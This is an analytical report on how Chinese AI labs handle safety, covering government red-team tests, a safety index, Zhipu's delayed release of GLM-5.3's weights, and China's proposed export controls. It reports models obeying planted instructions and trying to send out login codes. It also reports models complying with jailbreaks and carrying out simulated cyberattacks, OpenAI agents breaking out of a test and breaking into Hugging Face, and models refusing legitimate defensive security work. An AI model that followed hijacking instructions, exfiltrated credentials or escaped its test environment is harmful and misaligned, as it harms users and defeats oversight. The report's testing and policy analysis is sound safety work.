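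Fangcun received no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek, which supports its independence. Its chief executive, Li Xiaojian, told the Global Times that the problems are common to large models and not specific to DeepSeek. The newspaper's *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* also reports that the model approached or matched leading closed models in several areas. The Global Times is state media and Fangcun works in the Chinese market, so both have reasons to present the results favorably, but they still published a failure rate of 39%.

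### American and British government tests

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested three DeepSeek models in September 2025. When testers used publicly known jailbreaks, the models gave detailed answers to harmful requests in 95% to 100% of cases, compared with 5% to 12% for American models. When testers planted hostile instructions in the material an agent was working with, DeepSeek's R1 tried to send out login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*.

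Such figures depend heavily on which attacks the tester chooses. Two months later, the commercial tester Holistic AI found that a DeepSeek model resisted 87% of its jailbreak attempts. MiniMax's M2 resisted every attempt, as did Claude, while one of Alibaba's Qwen models resisted only 32% (TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge*). The two testers examined different models, so their results don't contradict each other, but neither set of results represents Chinese models in general.

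CAISI's most thorough recent evaluation covers Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which it considered probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026. The results in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) are mixed:

- **Cyberattack.** The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when testers added a jailbreak. But it refused none of ten longer tasks in which an agent had to develop a way of exploiting a software flaw.
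- **Biology.** It answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models in the comparison but much more often than the American ones, and in more detail.
- **Hijacked agents.** None of 31 publicly known attacks took control of an agent running on the model. Against attacks that CAISI's software had tailored to each model, it held out longer than other open-weight models but less long than closed American ones.

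The hacking results suggest that GLM-5.2 reacts more to how malicious a request sounds than to what the work could be used for. Exploiting flaws is also a normal part of defensive security research, so refusing every such task would hinder that research. The biology results are harder to excuse, but CAISI measured only whether the model answered and how much detail it gave. The answers could have been wrong, and so less useful to an attacker than the figures suggest.

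CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on its own servers, without any filters that Zhipu may apply to its hosted chatbot. It tested the American models with their makers' filters on. The comparison is therefore unfair to Zhipu's chatbot, though it is a fair test of the version anyone can download. It even understates the danger of that version, because CAISI didn't test copies with the safeguards removed.

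A lag in capability can't explain all of the difference. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, an American model from February 2026. CAISI also included Opus 4.6 in its safeguard and security tests, so at least part of the comparison is between models of similar ability.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) joined CAISI in testing Moonshot's Kimi K3. They first published their findings on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models between steps 28 and 29.

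Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own if someone gave it initial access and directed it to attack. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real attack would often be harder. In a separate test with 41 known software flaws, the model never achieved the most serious result, running any code it chose, while the leading models did so 20 times on average.

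The model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting any of this. The two institutes had switched off the American models' filters to measure what those models could do, so the assessment doesn't compare Moonshot's safeguards with American ones. It does show that a Chinese company had given a model some ability to carry out cyberattacks without safeguards that stopped it from attempting them. Three months later, Moonshot weakened the hacking ability of its next model, but it has not said whether this assessment influenced the decision.

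UK AISI had also found DeepSeek's safeguards against cyber misuse easy to bypass, according to *AI Under Heaven*, a newsletter from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute.

CAISI also measured political censorship, where the Chinese models' limits were much stricter. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking censored its answers in Chinese about as heavily as DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested, but was relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. The filing rules require companies to control political content for users in mainland China, and the difference between languages strongly suggests that such rules change how models behave. No comparable rule requires Chinese models to refuse dangerous biology questions, and GLM-5.2 answered far more of those than American models did.

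### Whether the measures favour Western labs

Chinese industry insiders have objected that outsiders judge their companies from a Western perspective. Several of the index's indicators support this objection. A company can gain credit by signing the European Union's code of practice, reporting to a G7 process, publishing a whistleblower policy or answering the Future of Life Institute's own survey. A Chinese company gains little at home from any of these, and China is not a member of the G7. Of the seven experts, only Zeng Yi, a professor at Renmin University, works in China.

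The institute accepts part of the criticism. It says that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor safety work, and that experts' backgrounds influence their judgments. It also says that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because their regulators expect different things of them.

If the index mainly rewards publication, the gap between countries should be largest in the domains where the experts relied on documents. Converting the letter grades back into points gives a rough average for each country and domain, which can be used to test this.

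| Domain | Five American companies | Three Chinese companies | Gap | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.78 | 0.00 | 1.78 | Published tests and outside reviews |
| Safety frameworks | 1.94 | 0.47 | 1.47 | Published frameworks |
| Governance | 1.60 | 0.23 | 1.37 | Company structure, whistleblower policies |
| Information sharing | 2.20 | 0.90 | 1.30 | Disclosures, signatures, policy positions |
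| Existential safety | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.72 | Published strategies and research |
| Current harms | 1.48 | 1.37 | 0.11 | Benchmarks, incidents, user protection |

Letter grades are coarse, so only large differences mean much. But the gap is at least 0.7 points in the five domains that rely mainly on documents and close to zero in the one that relies most on how models behave, as expected if the objection is right.

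Another explanation could be that Chinese companies' models are about as safe as Western ones in everyday use, but the companies do less about catastrophic risk. They would then do well on current harms, the domain furthest from catastrophic risk and closest to what the Chinese state regulates, and badly elsewhere. The index can't separate these explanations, because current harms differs from the other domains in both the evidence used and the risks covered.

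The current harms grades may favour the Chinese companies, because Chinese courts and newspapers may reveal fewer cases of harm. Lawsuits over self-harm lowered the grades of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a $375 million jury finding over children's safety counted against Meta.

The objection applies even more strongly to a recent count of published tests. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021. It found model-specific safety results for 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine of those had results published at or before launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

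The count includes 116 research models. SemiAnalysis treated every size and version as a separate release and did not apply a flagship model's results to its smaller versions. A company that published test results for one large model and released ten smaller versions would therefore score one in eleven. SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank companies' safety, and it gave no figure for American developers. The count is good evidence that outsiders seldom get test results for Chinese models, but it can't show that Chinese companies test less than American ones.

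Direct tests of catastrophic risks are the best way to choose between the two explanations, because a model's answers don't depend on what its maker publishes. The biology results favour the second explanation, because GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models in CAISI's comparison answered sensitive questions much more often than American models did. Neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 refused complex hacking tasks, and that finding doesn't depend on what their makers published either.

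A Chinese company could still object to CAISI as the tester because it belongs to the US Commerce Department, whose secretary used its 2025 results to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Its safeguard tests are also private, so outsiders can't repeat them exactly. But CAISI also reported that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking well and was probably the best open-weight model available, which a tester trying to discredit Chinese AI would be unlikely to emphasise. On hacking, a British institute took part in the tests of Kimi K3, and CAICT had separately found medium or high risks in most of the Chinese models it examined.

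Fangcun's tests make it hard to dismiss concern about losing control of DeepSeek's model as a foreign idea, but they don't show that Chinese models are worse than American ones in this respect. OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test three months earlier.

The finding that Chinese labs rarely publish tests of dangerous capabilities also holds, but only as a finding about what they disclose. SemiAnalysis found no major Chinese developer that had published tests covering cyberattack, biology and loss of control for a frontier text model.

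The grades for safety frameworks are fair to Zhipu, which promised in Seoul to publish a framework and fell short of a standard it had accepted, but less fair to DeepSeek and Alibaba, which never made that promise. The governance grades are the most doubtful. They depend partly on whether a company publishes a whistleblower policy, and the experts disagreed about how to grade companies with no policy and no reported retaliation. An F in governance may reflect little more than a lack of published material for the institute to review.

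## Decisions about releasing model weights

In August 2026, Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model had become better at hacking than the company expected. No Chinese rule required the delay, and nobody has reported an official request for it. That spring and summer, DeepSeek and Moonshot published the weights of strong models without any known safety delay. In October, Beijing proposed export controls that would give it a say over future releases, though the proposed thresholds for frontier models have more to do with protecting Chinese technology than preventing misuse. Almost all of this evidence concerns cyberattacks.

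### What a company gives up

A company that hosts a model can watch for suspicious requests, block a user, and fix a fault for everyone at once. Suppose Zhipu learned that a certain phrasing got GLM-5.3 to write working attack code. It could add a filter to its own service the same day. For downloaded copies, it could only publish a corrected version and hope people switched, and anyone who wanted the attack code would keep the old one.

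Users can also remove the safeguards that come with the weights, and China's service rules don't apply to anyone who runs them abroad or privately. Regulation could therefore substitute for a leader's concern about the risks only before publication, while the company can still withhold the model. The service rules don't cover whether it should.

### GLM-5.3 from launch to download

Zhipu had released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model, and its gains come entirely from further training on practical tasks. The release went as follows:

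- **14 August.** Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 as a hosted service and said it would delay the weights by two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Until then, only selected partners and verified users would get its most sensitive hacking functions, as KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reported.
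- **17 August.** OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to the launch page and warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".
- **18 August.** The weights were on neither Hugging Face nor its Chinese counterpart ModelScope, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026).
- **27 August.** Zhipu made the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, available under the permissive MIT licence.
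- **28 August.** The full model's weights appeared on Hugging Face.

The last two dates come from Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*. Zhipu seems to have kept to its schedule, since 28 August is exactly two weeks after the launch, although Cornelißen writes that the company missed its announced date.

### What Zhipu assessed and changed

Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports scores on three hacking tests and compares them with other models' scores. CyberGym tests whether a model can trigger a known bug in real software. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning bugs in a browser engine into an attack. ExploitGym counts completed attacks in a set of 869 tasks.

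| Model | CyberGym | ExploitBench | ExploitGym tasks completed in two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 77.2% | 24.4% | 29 |
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 54.4% | 105 |
| Kimi K3 | 80.0% | 32.2% | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 78.0% | 181 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 76.5% | 216 |

GLM-5.3 was about as good as the American models at triggering bugs but well behind at exploiting them. It scored much higher than GLM-5.2 on both exploitation tests. Zhipu reported these results itself, and noze found no entry for GLM-5.3 on CyberGym's public leaderboard on 18 August.

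Zhipu wrote that the model's hacking ability had developed faster than expected. That is only partly convincing, because the company had trained the model on hacking tasks. According to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Zhipu rewarded the model for finding software flaws but did not intend its ability to exploit them to more than double. Zhipu should have expected some improvement in that ability, though the size of the increase may well have been a surprise.

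During the two weeks, Zhipu evaluated the model with vetted security partners, but the model card doesn't describe the tests, their results or any changes made because of them. The hacking scores on the card are the same as those announced on 14 August, so either the extra work left the model's hacking ability unchanged or Zhipu didn't measure it again. The company may have trained the model to refuse more requests, but a user can undo that training. Cornelißen concludes that outsiders can't judge what the delay achieved.

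The delay also gave defenders little time. Zhipu had opened a public register of 2,436 software flaws found by its models and partner organisations. On 18 August, the details of 2,383 of them were still under embargo. Developers probably could not fix most of these flaws in the ten days before anyone could download a model that could find some of them again.

One lasting change was to the licence. GLM-5.2 has an MIT licence, but the GLM-5.3 licence requires companies to pass a security review by Zhipu before using the model commercially if they sell access to hosted models and, with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $10 billion. The review could improve safeguards at a large cloud provider, but a criminal with a downloaded copy would ignore the licence.

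### Whether officials asked for the delay

China's commerce ministry was already holding closed-door talks with Zhipu about model weights that June, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026). It says officials were considering options from light registration to keeping the most capable models in China, but had decided nothing. In July, the ministry consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign users' downloads of weights, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*.

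An informal request is therefore possible, but it would not explain Zhipu's actions well. The ministry was worried about foreigners obtaining Chinese technology, and delaying a worldwide release by two weeks would not prevent that. Zhipu may have hoped to show officials that companies could manage the risks themselves. It also had foreign customers to reassure, and Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering rules for open models.

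The delay was probably voluntary, which makes it better evidence of safety conduct than a filing test. But Zhipu gave up little by waiting two weeks, since it could sell access to the hosted model from the first day. In November, it announced plans to delay the weights of GLM-5.4 too, which suggests that staged release is becoming its normal practice.

### How comparable models came out

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The gap was nearly as long as Zhipu's, but Moonshot isn't known to have given safety as the reason for the delay. Four days before the deadline, the British and American testers reported that K3's safeguards were weak, but Moonshot still published the weights. A worried company might have postponed the release, though K3 performed well below the best American models in the same tests.

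DeepSeek published V4's weights in April, and there is no report that it delayed them for safety reasons. By August, a newer version of V4 Pro scored 83.3% on CyberGym in Zhipu's table, barely below GLM-5.3. So Zhipu's caution can't be explained simply by GLM-5.3 being uniquely good at triggering bugs.

American labs have kept permanent control over their strongest hacking capabilities. Anthropic first gave its Mythos model only to organisations it trusted, so that they could repair their own systems, and then made a weaker version for the public (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). OpenAI announced in September that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking capabilities of GPT-6 Astra.

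| Model | Known measure against hacking | What the company can still control |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4, April 2026 | No safety delay | Its own hosted service |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | No safety delay | Its own hosted service |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Two-week delay, with restricted functions | Its own hosted service; some very large hosting firms, through the licence |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Full functions only for selected testers | All authorised use |
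| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Hacking material removed from training | Its own hosted service |

OpenAI can widen or narrow access to Astra as it learns more. Zhipu had that option for two weeks. Moonshot removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro, a measure that doesn't require it to control access after release.

### What Beijing wants from open weights

Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in July to "encourage open source and openness". Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes his support as unconditional. Webster disagrees, because Xi next called for strengthening awareness of risk and keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster's reading is more convincing, and it also fits the actions of the rest of the government. The planning ministry has tied open-source sharing to compliance systems, and the standards body has begun drafting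 rules for releasing and reusing open models.

Worldwide adoption brings China influence and may bring its cloud companies customers. Just Security reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year. Foreign developers have built important national models on them, including Japan's Rakuten AI 3.0, based on DeepSeek V3, and Singapore's Sea-Lion, based on Qwen. Publishing weights also helps start-ups that can't get enough chips to serve all their users, because other firms can host the models.

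Webster argues that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so it must have considered the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. That follows only if officials actually assessed those risks, and no such assessment is public. He gives several reasons why they might tolerate open models:

- The state already watches the Chinese internet closely, so dissidents who used a model to organise would be easy to trace.
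- Hostile governments could already hack Chinese systems, and an attacker needs skill and resources as well as a model.
- Companies can reduce the danger of biological weapons in other ways, such as leaving key information out of the training data.
- American models are ahead, so any new danger will probably appear in the United States first and give China time to react.

The last reason is risky for everyone else because it holds only if an American lab notices the danger and tells others before a Chinese lab publishes a model with the same ability. Several Chinese experts told Webster that they expect Americans to encounter such dangers first, but he can only infer that officials rely on this.

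A serious incident could change the policy. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects Beijing would respond by closing off releases and keeping quiet about what happened, as it did with Covid-19. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes a milder possibility, in which officials apply different rules to different levels of risk.

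### The export controls of October 2026

On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export-control list, 23 of them related to AI. The proposal would ban exports of 14 of the 40 and require a licence for the other 26. The public could comment until 15 November. Five days later, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) still described the scope as unsettled. According to CNews, a Reuters source said the government could adopt the controls before the end of the year.

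The table shows the AI technologies most relevant to frontier labs. Its last column follows the classification in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

| Technology | Proposed rule | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI that writes malicious code and evades defences, above set thresholds | Ban | State security |
| Models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category | Ban | State security |
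| High-performance agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | Ban | Mixed |
| Weights and other core technology of frontier models | Licence | Intellectual property |
| AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities | Licence | State security |
| AI chip designs and large computing clusters | Licence | Intellectual property |

A model counts as frontier if it was trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten for performance, usage, safety or training efficiency. By 20 October, no released Chinese model had reached the computing threshold, and the largest had used about a fifth of that amount. Four, including Kimi K3, had crossed the size threshold.

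Under China's planned export controls on AI, foreign customers could still use covered models through websites, apps and APIs without a licence. Technology already in the public domain is exempt, so the controls would not affect the published weights of K3 or GLM-5.3. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), running a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export, but a Chinese company using its own foreign servers could qualify for an automatic licence.

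New open models in the licensed categories would also get automatic licences. A ministry spokesperson suggested that companies could report a release and proceed immediately. But Colville points out in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that automatic licences for importing goods usually take ten working days, and that nobody has yet used them for technology exports. He expects Beijing mainly to monitor releases, but it could later use the system to delay or block one.

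One obligation, in force since 16 October, requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies, including exports already under way. It is less clear whether publishing free weights counts as an export. The rule names sales, licensing and foreign takeovers, but ChinaTalk notes that the registration form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant to cover open releases.

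### Safety or technology leakage

The commerce ministry says it wants to stop malicious groups from using AI to attack critical infrastructure and to keep AI under human control. Those aims fit the ban on malicious-code technology well. Colville reports that this item also covers sandbox escape and self-replication, which researchers associate with loss of control. If the ban applies to general-purpose models, a lab that wanted to publish one above the thresholds would have to weaken it or keep it within China. China would then have a binding limit on releases based on a dangerous capability, a limit its service rules lack.

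The explanation fits the frontier-model thresholds poorly, because they are mainly about technology leakage. Kimi K3 exceeds the size threshold, while GLM-5.3 falls below it with 753 billion parameters, although Zhipu's tests show that GLM-5.3 is better at hacking. A high enough ranking could still bring GLM-5.3 under the controls, but so could a high ranking for safety, which is hardly a sign of danger. The licence also covers architecture designs and methods for faster training, which matter much more to a competitor than to a criminal.

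The controls could temporarily make releases less careful. They exempt technology that is already public, which ChinaTalk observes gives companies a reason to publish large models before the final rules are issued. DeepSeek published DeepInfer, software for running models efficiently, four days after the controls were announced, though the timing may be a coincidence.

The draft's list of AI capabilities does not cover biological weapons. The draft would ban exports of certain techniques for modifying pathogens, according to the National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026). But the AI items that Akin and Colville describe include no threshold that a lab could use to decide whether to publish a model that explains such techniques.

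### The case for openness

Defenders have already benefited from open weights. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the safeguards on American models made them refuse to help. Cornelißen describes a software maintainer whose commercial model similarly would not analyse a flaw in his own code. Organisations that can't send confidential code to another company can also run an open model on their own machines.

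Providers could solve part of this problem without publishing weights by giving verified defenders access to their models. Unlike open weights, this would require providers to grant access quickly enough to help someone in the middle of an attack, and to accept small foreign organisations as well as large American ones.

Outsiders can also examine an open model without the developer's permission. CAISI could run GLM-5.2 on its own servers and publish the weaknesses it found. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* lists such independent testing among the main benefits of open weights, along with access for start-ups, teachers and governments. Testing a model after release can guide the development of the next one, but it can't prevent the release of a dangerous model.

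Another argument is that a published model adds little to what attackers already have. Cornelißen calculates that even a heavily compressed copy of GLM-5.3 needs 217 gigabytes of memory, while an attacker could buy access to a hosted model for about $20. But the hosting company can block that attacker. The hardware barrier is also lower than Cornelißen's figure suggests. Software described by noze runs GLM-5.2, which is the same size, in about 25 gigabytes of memory by reading most of the model from disk. This is slow, but someone looking for a single flaw may be willing to wait.

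DeepLearning.AI suggests that fears about open models may be exaggerated, since Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice in the British and American tests. That is fair evidence about K3 but much weaker evidence about GLM-5.3, which did far better than K3 on ExploitBench in Zhipu's own tests.

### The case against

A lab cannot recall weights once it has published them, because deleting the original page leaves existing copies untouched. When Zhipu launched GLM-5.3, it acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people changed or used the model once they had it. The model card has since recorded about 410,000 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions made from the model.

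Publishing a dangerous model is therefore a much worse mistake than delaying a harmless one. If Zhipu delays a harmless model, it loses some weeks and perhaps some users to Moonshot, but it can't correct the mistake of publishing a dangerous one, and later versions only help people who choose to install them. This is a reason to delay longer when tests are inconclusive and, as Moonshot tried to do, to remove dangerous knowledge before publication.

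Open releases also limit what American restrictions can achieve. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, as the UK's AI Security Institute estimated, limiting a hacking capability to registered users gives defenders only about that long to prepare before a similar one is freely available. The delay is still valuable because defenders can use the restricted model to find and fix flaws first.

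Axios reported in August that researchers at the security company Dream had found that attackers used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The article doesn't identify the underlying model, so the attack can't be attributed to a particular Chinese release.

If releasing a model's weights proved to be a mistake, Chinese authorities could limit the damage better at home than abroad. They could order Chinese websites to take down the model and stop public services that run on it, though private copies would survive. They have no such power over servers in other countries. Foreigners could therefore face a danger that the authorities had already reduced for the Chinese public, and Chinese companies and ministries could remain exposed to attacks from abroad.

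## Whether regulation, belief or competition explains the conduct

State rules are the best explanation for how Chinese labs handle prohibited content. They explain much less of what the labs do about cyberattacks, and hardly any of what they do about biological weapons or loss of control, because few binding rules cover these risks. Three other causes could account for the rest: the leaders' beliefs, competitive incentives, and the labs' position behind the frontier with too few advanced chips. All four causes can operate at once, and a single decision is often consistent with several of them.

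### What each explanation predicts

The table gives each explanation's main prediction, with one fact for it and one against.

| Main cause | Prediction | Fact that fits | Fact that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| State rules | Labs under the same rules act alike on the risks covered and do little about others | Kimi K2 Thinking censored its answers heavily in Chinese but much less in English | Moonshot removed hacking data although no rule required it |
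| Leaders' beliefs | Labs with worried leaders do more in any country, even at a cost | Anthropic leads the AI Safety Index, and Mistral, whose head dismisses extreme risk, comes last | xAI got a failing grade, though Elon Musk has warned about AI since 2014 |
| Competition | Labs keep safety measures that are cheap or attract customers, and drop those that help rivals | Four American labs weakened their pledges to pause | DeepSeek, which puts AGI before profit, scores lowest of the three Chinese companies |
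| Distance from the frontier, with scarce computing power | Labs add safeguards as their models become dangerous, and test more when they have more chips | Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3's weights after its hacking ability jumped | GLM-5.2 had weaker biology safeguards than American models, including one about as good at hacking |

The index supports the belief explanation less strongly than its highest and lowest rankings suggest. Part of the match between leaders' beliefs and labs' scores comes from the scoring method, because the Future of Life Institute gives credit for what leaders say about extreme risk and for endorsing the Statement on Superintelligence. Zhipu also scores only 0.01 points more than Alibaba, although Zhipu's Zhang Peng signed the statement and Alibaba's leaders rarely mention such risks.

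Choices that require a sacrifice are better evidence of belief. The institute reports that Anthropic was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, so it refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. But Anthropic also weakened its pledge to pause, so its leaders' convictions were apparently not strong enough for them to let competitors get ahead.

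Competition affects labs in both countries, so it can explain a difference between them only if it is stronger in one country or rewards different conduct in each. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a harsh Chinese market. The World AI Conference in Shanghai featured more than 100 models in 2025 and far fewer in 2026. Chat services earn little in China, and a growing share of the labs' revenue comes from abroad. A start-up trying to survive in this market has good reason to release models quickly, but foreign business customers could also push it to make them safer.

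Commercial pressure does not easily explain DeepSeek's low score. DeepSeek cares least about revenue among the Chinese companies, so it should do best among them if the need for revenue were the main obstacle to safety work. Competition better explains decisions about open weights. Heads of Chinese labs said at the conference that the government had not pressed them to close their models, and they described Alibaba's decision to keep some models closed as a business choice.

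The lag behind American labs affects how Chinese start-ups think about danger. As Nathan Labenz summarised their reasoning on The Cognitive Revolution, by the time a start-up reaches a certain capability, American models have had it for months, people have jailbroken them, and nothing terrible has happened. Moonshot's aim of not advancing hacking capabilities beyond those of the world's leading models follows the same logic.

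This reasoning works poorly for open weights, because a year without major incidents involving hosted American models is little evidence of what people will do with copies that nobody controls. The lag also can't explain the lack of whistleblower policies, because a company can write one however capable its models are.

Concordia AI's monitoring platform offers a more direct test, because it plots safety scores against capability scores for 47 models. Labenz found that the closed models, mostly American, were at or slightly above the line on which safety keeps pace with capability, while the open models, mostly Chinese, were below it. If Chinese labs were simply at an earlier stage, their models would be less capable but as safe as American models had been at that level. The comparison can't separate the effects of nationality and openness, and Labenz had not checked exactly what the scores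 measure, but it suggests that distance from the frontier is only part of the explanation.

### The narrow spread of Chinese scores

The three Chinese companies in the July 2026 index score between 0.47 and 0.88, a spread of 0.41 points. The five American companies score between 0.65 and 2.66, a spread of 2.01, almost five times as wide. One would expect a narrower Chinese spread if Chinese institutions left company heads less freedom to run their labs differently from one another.

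Management researchers call that freedom managerial discretion. An executive has it when they can think of several courses of action that powerful shareholders, officials and others will accept or can't block. *How national systems differ in their constraints on corporate executives* (Crossland and Hambrick, 2007) compared three countries and argued that national values, ownership and boards constrain executives to different degrees. *Differences in managerial discretion across countries* (Crossland and Hambrick, 2011) extended the idea to 15 countries and found more discretion in those with individualistic values, tolerance of uncertainty, looser social norms, dispersed share ownership, common law and flexible rules for employers. Where executives had more discretion, they also had more influence on their companies' performance.

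The United States has most of these features, while China has concentrated ownership and no common-law tradition. If the finding carries over to AI safety, a leader who worries about safety and one who doesn't would run very different labs in the United States but fairly similar ones in China, and the index scores fit that prediction.

They can't prove it, though. Three companies will usually have a smaller spread than five, but this explains only part of the difference. Of the ten possible groups of three American companies, the closest (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) still has a spread of 0.65 points, and the average spread is 1.49.

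The bottom of the scale is a bigger problem, because all three Chinese companies failed both risk assessment and existential safety. A lab that did nothing in these areas would score zero, as would one that did almost enough to pass, so differences between the companies may not show up in the index.

None of the three companies failed in the current harms domain, but Zhipu and Alibaba scored a full point more than DeepSeek. This is the largest gap between Chinese companies in any domain, even though the state regulates current harms most and the same rules apply to all three.

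### How much Chinese company heads matter

Research on company finances also casts doubt on the idea that leaders of Chinese companies have little influence. Kleindienst, Haj Youssef and colleagues (2024), in *Does the CEO effect differ in times of crisis?*, studied listed companies in China and the United States from 2003 to 2017, with about 26,000 annual observations for each country. They divided the variation in return on assets, a measure of profitability, among the year, the industry, the company and the CEO. The CEO accounted for 26.46% of the variation in China and 17.75% in the United States.

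The two figures are for slightly different jobs. Kleindienst and colleagues used the chief executive for American companies and the chair of the board for Chinese ones, who is typically the controlling shareholder and makes the main decisions. They suggest that such a chair faces fewer constraints than an American chief executive, who answers to other owners. They found no earlier research on the CEO effect in China to compare with their result.

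*The board chair effect across countries* (Krause, Li and colleagues, 2019) also found that chairs affect company performance considerably more in China and Germany than in the United States and Britain. The paper distinguishes freedom to choose a company's actions, which belongs mostly to the chief executive, from freedom to choose its objectives, which belongs more to the board. A chair with wide freedom could therefore adopt preventing a catastrophe as an objective, even if it brought no profit.

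Liang Wenfeng, as DeepSeek's majority owner, resembles the powerful Chinese owners in these studies. He has little freedom over how DeepSeek's models answer politically sensitive questions, but a good deal over whether to pay for testing them for biological weapons risks. The studies concern financial results, so they can't show how much influence he has on safety, but they make it less likely that Chinese labs score alike because their leaders are powerless. It is at least as plausible that the leaders could have done more about catastrophic risk and chose other priorities.

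### Mistral as a test of regulation alone

Having a law does not seem to be enough to make a lab score well on safety. The European Union is a leader in AI safety regulation, but Mistral, its best-known lab, came last in the index with 0.33 points, behind Meta and xAI.

The timing makes this a weak test. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, and the European Commission could not enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models until 2 August. Mistral's score therefore reflects how a company behaved before the Commission could punish it for breaking those rules. In China, by contrast, the CAC can keep a chatbot offline until its maker satisfies officials.

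Other companies did respond to the deadlines. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance dates approached. Mistral faced the same European deadline but published none. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has a low opinion of warnings about extreme risk, which could explain the difference. If so, how a company responds to a law without enforcement depends a good deal on its leader's beliefs.

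The grades for current harms fit the view that enforcement matters. Mistral got an F, while Zhipu and Alibaba, whose regulator already enforces content rules, each got a C-. But this compares only one European company with two Chinese ones, and a third Chinese company, DeepSeek, got a D-, not much better than Mistral.

### The case that rules can replace conviction

A legal rule binds a company whatever its leader thinks. It is harder to escape than a founder's promise, which can lapse if the founder changes their mind, loses control of the company or finds that competitors won't make the same promise. The rule also covers the lab in the country that worries least about safety, which matters for open weights because one careless release can undo every other lab's restraint.

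Beijing has used this power against its own companies' commercial interests. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Chinese companies with models like ChatGPT could not launch them for roughly six months in 2023 while officials wrote standards. No American lab leader has held back a whole national industry in this way out of conviction. The Chinese government has also sharply restricted private tutoring and limited the hours when children may play video games, so it is willing to impose large losses on an industry when it considers the harm serious.

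The rules may eventually cover worse risks. Labenz left China believing that the labs expect safety standards to become stricter as models improve and are prepared to meet them. A draft cybercrime law from January 2026 would require AI companies to monitor for and report the bulk generation of malicious code. As far as Labenz knew in the summer, it had not taken effect. If it did, China would have a binding rule on cyberattacks that applied to labs whether or not their founders worried about the risk.

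But Labenz doubted that companies would tell him if they found the regulators too demanding. He paid for the trip himself, but Anthropic sponsored the episode, in which he ranked Anthropic as one of the two safest labs. The 2023 delay was also mainly about content, not dangers such as biological weapons.

### The criticism that labs only comply

Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the Shanghai conference in July 2026, concluded that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own. Writing with colleagues, he reports that the labs find the existing rules burdensome. He found that they paid little attention to chemical, biological or nuclear misuse, and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities.

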